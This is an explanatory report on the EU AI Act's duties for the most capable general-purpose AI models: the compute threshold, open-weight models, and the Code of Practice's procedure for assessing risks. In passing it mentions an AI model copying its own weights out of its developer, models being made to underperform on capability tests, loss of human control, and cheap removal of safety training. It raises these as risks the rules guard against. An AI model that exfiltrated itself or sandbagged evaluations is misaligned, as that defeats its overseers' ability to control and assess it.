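# The EU AI Act and frontier AI risk: near-term and long-term consequences

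## What the AI Act requires of the most advanced models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Its main legal basis is the EU's power to regulate its internal market. According to the first recital of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), its purpose is to improve the functioning of that market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Recitals are the numbered reasons printed before the articles of an EU law. They help interpret the articles but impose no duties. Largely because of this market basis, the Act's coverage of a company depends mostly on whether it offers something in the EU, and much less on whether it has built something dangerous.

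Most of the Act regulates products, which it calls AI systems, according to their use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and high-risk uses such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. A lower tier, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, mainly needs labelling. Chapter V instead regulates general-purpose AI models, the large trained models that companies build into such products, whatever their eventual use. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no such chapter. It was added while the member states' governments and the European Parliament worked on the text. European Sources Online, an information service on EU affairs, dates the governments' position to 6 December 2022, less than a week after the release of ChatGPT, and the Parliament's to 14 June 2023. The governments'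 draft contained some provisions on general-purpose systems, and the Parliament's added duties for "foundation models". The compromise of 9 December 2023 produced the present arrangement, with some duties for all general-purpose models and more for the most capable.

The Act uses the similar terms "high-risk" and "systemic-risk" for different things. A high-risk system is a product with a sensitive use, and its software may have modest capabilities. A systemic-risk model is one of the most capable models, and its provider has duties even if no customer uses it for a sensitive purpose. National authorities supervise most products, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office.

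In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act. It postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 but changed the rules on models very little. In Chapter V, it replaced only the paragraph on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification rules and the duties, remain as adopted in 2024.

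### The terms that decide who has duties

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and that developers can build into a variety of products. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article in its current form. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for money or for free. A provider can be based anywhere, so the term includes an American or Chinese laboratory that offers its model to European customers.

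A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, with or without payment, so a company that gives its model away can still fall under the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. Recital 97 adds that the company must comply if it later places the model on the market. The Act is therefore hard to apply to a model that a laboratory uses only internally.

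A risk must meet three conditions to count as systemic under the Act. First, it must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a natural reading, this excludes harms that any small, old model could cause just as easily. Second, it must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model through the products built on it to their users.

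The European Commission, in its questions and answers on general-purpose models, paraphrases this as "risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced" models at any given point in time. The standard therefore changes as the field advances. A model that led the world in 2024 may be ordinary by 2027, though it will be no less able to do harm. The Act also sets a fixed threshold by presuming that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training) has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate other models.

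The Act defines systemic risk more broadly than frontier AI risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from misuse of the most capable models or from models acting outside human control. Recital 110's examples include major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health, as well as harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Work on false content and work on model-assisted cyberattacks both count as work on systemic risk, so a provider could do a lot on the first and little on the second. The recital also names the factors that matter most for severe harm. Risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and it depends on misuse and on the model's reliability, security and autonomy.

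### The duties

Article 53 sets out four main duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- Draw up technical documentation on the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, keep it current, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- Give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
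- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have reserved their works.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The Act makes an exception for open-source models. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, does not have to write the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. The exception does not cover systemic-risk models, whose providers must meet all four requirements.

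Every provider must also cooperate with the Commission. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there, unless the open-source exception covers the model. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years and answers to the AI Office alongside the provider or in its place. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must stop representing the provider and tell the AI Office why.

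None of this obliges anyone to make a model safer. For frontier AI risk, the value of Article 53 lies mostly in the documentation that the AI Office can ask to see. The safety duties are in Article 55, which applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. They must:

- Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
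- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
- Keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

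An incident counts as serious under the Act only if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so a near miss does not qualify.

Article 55 is the Act's main provision on frontier AI risk, and it is very short. It does not name the dangers to test for, set a level of risk above which a provider must hold a model back, or require anyone other than the provider to run the tests. It requires "adequate" cybersecurity, but the definitions in Article 3 do not explain what that means. The Act leaves these details to other documents. European standards bodies may write a harmonised standard, and a provider that followed it would be legally presumed to comply with the duties as far as the standard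 covers them. Until such a standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice. The Commission published the code for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. A code has less legal force than a standard and brings no presumption of compliance. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that its alternative is adequate.

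This brevity is partly a weakness. A provider and the Commission can read "assess and mitigate" very differently, and the Commission will find it harder to defend a fine in court when the duty behind it is vague. But legislators in 2024 could not have listed the dangers of models that nobody had yet trained. A duty to test at the state of the art becomes more demanding as the field advances, without a new vote in Parliament.

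The Act's text also leaves a tension unresolved over risks that arise during a model's development. Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, and Recital 110 places systemic risks along the model's entire lifecycle, yet Article 2 excludes development activity before the model reaches the market. These provisions are reasonably consistent if a provider that has placed a model on the market must answer for how it built that model, but they are hard to reconcile when harm occurs before the model reaches the market, whether or not it ever does.

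### The timetable

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, as a National Law Review guide for company executives notes. The Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring into line any model that was on the market before the duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

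The 2027 date has limited importance for frontier models. A model first offered in July 2025 will be two years old when its grace period ends, and every new model since then has had to meet the duties from its first day on the market. But 2 August 2027 is still the natural line between the near term and the long term. From then on, no general-purpose model on the EU market will be exempt because of its age, and the Commission will have held its powers for a full year. Poor results before that date may only reflect a law that is still starting up, but that explanation will be less convincing afterwards.

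### How such a law could lower the risk

Legal duties do not necessarily lower risk, and a few years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that they had. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced models carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per year without the law and a 0.5 per cent chance with it. The probability of two years without a catastrophe would be 0.99², or about 98 per cent, without the law, and 0.995², or about 99 per cent, with it. These probabilities are so close that nobody could infer from two such years that the law had halved the risk. The evidence has to come from earlier steps in the process by which a legal duty prevents harm. A duty could do this by at least six routes.

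The law can give the regulator information it would otherwise lack. Companies know far more about their models than governments do, and the AI Office cannot act on a danger it has never heard of. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Later, the provider must supply documentation on request and report incidents. These duties work if the AI Office learns something the company had not already published, early enough to matter, and acts differently because of it, such as by demanding a further test or opening a case. Success will be hard to see from outside because the Act's confidentiality rules cover much of what providers hand over. The visible signs are the Commission's own decisions and the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 obliges it to publish.

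Testing can find a danger before users or attackers do. The AI Act's effect is hard to isolate, because leading laboratories tested their models for dangerous abilities before any law required it. There would be evidence that the Act helped if it led to a test that would not otherwise have taken place, or made a company start testing seriously, and the findings changed a decision about the model. It would count against the Act if outsiders kept discovering dangerous abilities soon after release in models that had passed the required evaluations. Clean results prove little by themselves, since a weak test can pass an unsafe model.

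Safeguards are a more direct route, because providers must act on what they find by mitigating risks and protecting the model. A provider might block requests for help with weapons, guard the model's parameters better against theft, or delay a release until it has fixed a fault. An observer would need to see that the safeguard was new or stronger, that it withstood attack, and that the law was the reason for it. The law's role is the hardest to establish, because customers, other governments and companies' own policies also encourage stronger safeguards. The clearest evidence would be a change that a provider made after the Commission had objected. A company's statement that it acted because of the Act is weaker evidence, because the company has an interest in pleasing its regulator.

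Penalties can deter breaches that inspectors might not detect. In the simplest account, a company complies when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the cost of being caught, exceeds what it would gain from the breach. The fine can reach 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million. If a company thought it had a one in ten chance of receiving the 3 per cent fine, its expected cost would be 0.3 per cent of a year's turnover, which it might accept to release a leading model a few weeks sooner. Damage to its reputation and the possible loss of the European market strengthen the deterrent.

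The staggered timetable allows a rough test of whether penalties deter breaches. Between August 2025 and August 2026 providers had duties but faced no penalties, so if their conduct improved mainly after August 2026, that would suggest the penalties helped. The test is rough because a company that expects inspections in a year may start preparing immediately. A lack of fines could mean either that the penalties deterred every breach or that they were not enforced. It would be a bad sign if the Commission did not respond to known breaches.

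The bluntest way the Act can reduce risk is by keeping a model off the EU market, either because the Commission restricts it or because the company cannot meet the duties and decides not to offer it there. This reduces risk only if the company also repairs the model or holds it back elsewhere. Merely delaying the European launch by two months adds little safety. Someone abroad can still use a model that is unavailable in the EU to attack a European hospital, and thieves can still steal it from the laboratory. This route therefore protects least against harms that cross borders, which include some of the worst.

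Finally, the Act could have effects outside the EU. Foreign governments might copy its duties, or companies might apply worldwide what only EU law requires of them. Similarities between European and foreign rules would be weak evidence of the Act's influence, since both may have borrowed from what laboratories were already doing voluntarily. A foreign statute whose drafters drew on the Act would be better evidence, as would a company running the European tests on a model it never offered in Europe. Legislation is slow, so most of these effects would appear only after August 2027. Some could come sooner, without any foreign law. If a company sells one model everywhere, a safeguard it trains into that model to satisfy the AI Office protects people outside the EU as much as those in it.

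## Which models the law covers: the compute threshold and open-weight models

The safety duties of Article 55 apply only to systemic-risk models, so the Act's classification rules largely determine how much frontier AI risk it can address. A company has to check whether its model is a general-purpose model, and then whether it is advanced enough to carry systemic risk. The main test for both is training compute, measured in FLOP.

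### How a model enters the class

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model includes no numerical threshold, and its phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks" is open to dispute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rule of thumb: a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it performs a single task. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement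 on them.

Under Article 51, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the general-purpose threshold. In principle, a model below 10²⁵ FLOP could also qualify automatically, because the article refers to benchmarks and other technical tools. But the Commission had not set any such benchmarks when it wrote the guidelines, so only the compute threshold obliged a provider to notify the Commission. A company that trains an exceptionally capable model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP can therefore wait until the Commission identifies the model itself.

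A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The second condition matters more because developers allocate computing resources well in advance, as *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains. Under the guidelines, a provider should estimate its compute before the main training run begins and, if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, notify the Commission then. The AI Office should therefore learn of a frontier model months before customers do. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. Estimates may be off by 30 per cent, so a model reported at 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Providers near the threshold have to keep tracking their compute during training.

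A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* page says the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The provider carries the burden of proof and would normally offer actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can't cite its safeguards, because the Commission's view is that they manage the model's risk but don't remove it. That seems right, because attackers can get around safeguards or, with an open-weight model, remove them. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts the argument, they end that day, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

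The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts it appointed on 1 June 2026. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the criteria the Commission must consider under Annex XIII. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute. The others are the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results on benchmarks and capability evaluations (including its autonomy and the tools it can use), its reach among businesses, and its number of registered end-users. Under the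 annex, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. In that case, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

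### Working out the number

For most language models, anyone who knows two figures can estimate training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The guidelines give this formula for dense models, which use all of their parameters on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which activate only a small part of the network for each token, so for these models the formula should count only the active parameters.

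| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |

The inputs come from the developers' own publications: Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and Z.ai's release notes for GLM-5. All three models are open-weight, and the first two are no longer current. Llama 3.1's training compute is almost four times the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3's is a third of it. Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ and put the model over the threshold.

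DeepSeek reported that its model outperformed other open models, including Llama 3.1, on most of its benchmarks. If that is even roughly right, the Act's presumption applied to the weaker model but not the stronger one, which used less than a tenth as much compute.

These estimates cover only the main training run. The legal count also includes later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private training data. This could matter for GLM-5, which would cross the threshold with another 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outsiders can't tell from the published figures whether it did, but the provider can, because it can also calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

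### How the line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that initially takes 10²⁵ FLOP will take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years and 3.7 × 10²³ after three, which is not far above the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model.

Nobody knows precisely how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated from models of 2012 to 2023 that this compute halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. This is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. At those rates, the compute needed to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model would fall to between 3.6 × 10²³ and 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed in *On DeepSeek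 and Export Controls* (2025) that the reduction was about fourfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain appears only at large scale, in which case small models catch up more slowly than the averages suggest.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, weakens the measure further. Under the guidelines, the smaller model's total includes the compute used to generate private training data, even samples the developer discards, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP training a model with 400 billion active parameters, then uses it to generate a trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The company then trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on ten trillion tokens,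 including the generated ones, using another 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model's total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, though it has gained some of the larger model's abilities.

Compute spent when a model is used does not count toward the threshold, even though a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or if a user runs it a hundred times and keeps the best answer.

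Although these points suggest that the threshold is too high, European governments have mostly complained that it is too low. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on local firms. When the Commission published *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a handful of companies made systemic-risk models. By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Training budgets have grown, so 10²⁵ FLOP no longer singles out the most advanced models.

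Both complaints are correct, and no single compute threshold can resolve both. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would free many ordinary large models from duties that do little good in their case, but it would also leave efficient and distilled models even further below the threshold. For frontier AI risk, a higher threshold makes sense only if the Commission becomes more willing to designate models that fall below it.

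The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to adopt delegated acts, legal measures that amend details of a statute, when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. It could also add further thresholds. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early in the year made a review of the compute threshold a priority, ahead of work on the systemic-risk criteria. The reverse order would arguably have been better for safety, since the Commission needs the criteria to catch capable models that used little compute.

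### Why use compute at all?

The best argument for using compute is that a developer knows its compute budget before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Compute is also hard to dispute, because two engineers with the same records should calculate similar totals, even if they could disagree for months about whether a benchmark shows a dangerous ability. A compute threshold also spares small developers, since anyone who can pay for 10²⁵ FLOP can usually pay for a safety team. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds on such grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny.

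Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number to work. The comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 supports her view. The duties could instead apply once a model has a certain capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack of a given difficulty. Capability is much closer than compute to what people fear, but the regulator would need reliable tests for every worrying ability, would have to run them on many more models, and would get the results only after training. Developers would also have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests.

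*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing coverage on the company instead, for example on its spending on AI research and development. A small model distilled by a large laboratory would then be covered along with everything else the laboratory does. The approach works poorly when a small company builds something dangerous cheaply, or when a group modifies someone else's open-weight model.

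On paper, the Act handles these trade-offs reasonably by combining a compute threshold with designation. Bertuzzi reported that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have backed a revised threshold with a rebuttal mechanism, which would keep compute as the filter while making mistakes easier to correct. Californian law also uses a compute threshold, ten times higher than the Act's. The weakness of the European design is that the Commission has to find the models below the threshold that should be covered largely by itself.

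### When someone else modifies the model

Companies often train an existing model further. The Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

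A third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figure is 1.3 × 10²⁵, so a company could use more compute than the systemic-risk threshold to modify it and still pass the working test. Modifiers who neither know nor can estimate the original model's training compute instead use a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10²³ if it is not. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, this fallback is stricter than the ordinary rule.

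A modifier that does exceed the threshold needs to document only its changes and the new data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to be one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the safety duties.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute. Harmful modifications can use far less. Training Llama 3.1 405B on another 100 million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original compute. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from an earlier, smaller Llama model for under $200 while keeping its general capabilities. The one-third threshold is only indicative, and the Commission could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk however little compute it takes. But someone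 who publishes such a model anonymously is unlikely to notify the Commission.

### What changes for open-weight models

The Act does not count every open-weight model as open-source. The exemption from the documentation duties requires a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Licences that allow only research use don't qualify, nor do those that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 had such a clause for products with more than 700 million monthly users, so it would not have qualified, regardless of the model's compute. Developers may still include proportionate safety restrictions. They can't charge for the model, but they can sell optional support. Collecting users' personal data in return for access counts as charging, unless the data are used only for the model's security.

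A provider that meets these conditions does not have to produce either set of documentation or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. If its model is classified as posing systemic risk, the provider loses all three exemptions, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms, and takes on the safety duties of Article 55.

Some of those duties fit open weights poorly. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block an attacker or quickly repair a safeguard. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this for copies that run elsewhere. Protecting the weights from theft is important only until release.

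The Commission can demand documents, fine the provider of an open-weight model, and order it to withdraw or recall the model. It might get the files removed from the main download sites, but it can't delete them from the computers of people who already have them, and those people can pass them on. It can then act only indirectly, through product rules for companies that build the model into something they sell in the EU and through pressure on the provider over its next release.

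Scrutiny of an open-weight model therefore matters most before publication. Early notification gives the AI Office time to ask what the provider has tested and whether the model's safeguards survive further training. Under the guidelines, providers should also assess risks from the start of the main training run and before key decisions, and publishing the weights is one of the hardest to reverse. Below the compute threshold, the Act does not guarantee any of these checks. A provider can release a model trained with 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP under a suitable licence with only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

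### Providers outside the EU

According to the guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository places it on the market if people in the EU can download it, and the developer, not the repository, is the provider. A Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights on an American website can therefore have obligations under the Act.

A developer may try to avoid this by clearly excluding the EU in its terms. If a German company builds the model into a product anyway and sells it in Europe, the German company becomes the model's provider. The Commission can then regulate that company, but the company did not train the model and may know little about how it was made. This makes it a poor substitute for the developer for safety purposes, though the rule may well discourage European firms from using such models.

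When a developer has not excluded the EU, its authorised representative is the AI Office's practical link to the developer. The open-source exemption removes that link for models below the systemic-risk class, which appears to include several strong Chinese models if the published figures are complete. The Commission can still write to such a company, but collecting a fine would be much harder if the company has no European office, assets or paying customers. The threat of losing the European market would also be weak in that case, because people would go on downloading the weights.

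In late August 2026 the Commission sent formal requests for information to AI companies, including some in China. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed this in the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* and described two sets of requests. One, on safety, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and the other, on copyright and training data, went to about twenty. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and had published no list of names. Neither outlet reports which questions the Chinese companies received or how fully they answered. Receiving the safety questions would suggest that the Commission ranks their models among the most advanced, while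 receiving the copyright questions would show only that it treats them as providers of general-purpose models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much these gaps matter depends on how good open-weight models are. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (Cottier et al., 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, compared benchmark results and training compute and found that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks and estimated an average lag of only about three months. Because the methods differ, the drop from twelve months to three exaggerates how much the gap closed. Both estimates also predate the models released in 2026. Benchmarks may overstate open models' abilities if developers tune the models for the tests, in which case the lag on long, messy real-world tasks would be greater.

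Even a year's lag gives a regulator little time. Suppose a closed laboratory finds that its new model can plan serious cyberattacks, reports this to the AI Office and restricts access. Within three to twelve months, somebody may release an open-weight model with similar capabilities. If that model used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Office should have known about it before training began. If it used less, the Commission would have to designate it before release, based on evaluations that its developer has no duty to run.

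## The Code of Practice: how developers assess and limit severe risks

The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for meeting the safety duties that Article 55 states only briefly. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting. Their *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) divides the safety chapter into ten commitments and breaks these down into specific measures.

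### From the framework to the decision

A developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework, an account of how it assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. The developer must explain there when it will run quick tests during training, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. It also ranks most risks in tiers of rising danger, and for each of these risks it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. These estimates give the AI Office some warning of the next model. The developer must review the Framework at least once a year, and sooner if, for example, a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable.

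The developer then identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory for every signatory:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model could make attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier to cause, or more damaging.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
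- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer must also look for other risks that fit the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code's examples range from privacy to concentration of power. The developer can set any of these aside if it concludes that the risk isn't systemic for its model, but it can't set aside the four compulsory risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the compulsory list for covering fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation. That complaint is fair for the law as a whole, but for frontier AI risk the short list is an advantage, because a developer can't satisfy the Code by working hard on biased output while ignoring weapons.

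For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could occur and gathers evidence on how likely they are. Its model evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. In some cases, independent external evaluators must take part. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may use numbers or labels such as "moderate", so two companies with similar test results could give the AI Office estimates that are hard to compare.

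The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin, because the model may improve after testing, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and attackers may get around its safeguards.

Suppose a developer sets a tier at solving 50 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking tasks, and its new model solves 44 per cent. If users have typically raised earlier models' scores by ten percentage points by giving them better tools, the developer should allow the same margin here and treat the new model as having reached the tier.

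If a model's risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must not continue to develop, release or use it. The developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

### Safeguards, reports and responsibility

The safety mitigations must withstand attempts to defeat them, whether by jailbreaking (using prompts that bypass a model's restrictions) or by retraining the model. The Code suggests filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving users access in stages.

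The security mitigations protect the model from theft and unauthorised release. Each developer names the attackers it intends to withstand, but the Code sets a minimum, which Samwald and colleagues describe as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Developers must also guard against insiders, defined to include an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. The minimum does not include government hackers, so a developer has to plan for them only if it expects them to attack. The companies with the most capable models would find it hard to argue that they don't expect this. A model needs none of this protection if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little.

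The developer records all this in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify the decision that the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It also contains the evaluation results, the safeguards and their limitations, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model received and produced, and the AI Office can ask for more. Without random selection, a company could send only the samples that make the model look safe.

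Signatories must clearly assign responsibility for managing systemic risk at every level of the company. They can meet this requirement by having a board committee oversee the risk and a senior executive monitor it, provided that the executive doesn't also run research or products. Signatories must report serious incidents within fixed deadlines and keep documentation of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after its release.

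### What comes before release, and what the public sees

| When | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release | Confirm the Framework |
| Within five business days of confirming it | Give the AI Office the unredacted Framework |
| Before release | Finish the full risk assessment, put the necessary safeguards in place and find the risks acceptable |
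| By the day of release | Give the AI Office the Model Report |
| Every six months afterwards, for its most capable models | Update the Model Report |

The AI Office can let a company that it considers to be acting in good faith deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, but the company must still send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for proceeding. A developer can skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary if a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, meaning that the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and raises no new risk scenario. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the comparison even though it never went through the Code's assessment, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

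The public gets much less information than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries leave out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and outsiders can't check whether they match the full documents.

### GPT-6 Astra, step by step

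OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. As a signatory, it should have taken the model through all of these steps. Much of the record is public, but OpenAI made the release decision under its own Preparedness Framework, and neither its 1 September announcement nor its release-day summary mentions the Code. Its account under the Code is in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it also uses to comply with Californian law. The May 2026 version predates the findings on Astra, so linking the framework to those findings requires some inference.

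OpenAI documents its identification of risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the four compulsory risks in wording close to the Code's own. The framework makes the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company's legal provider in the EU, responsible for overseeing these risks.

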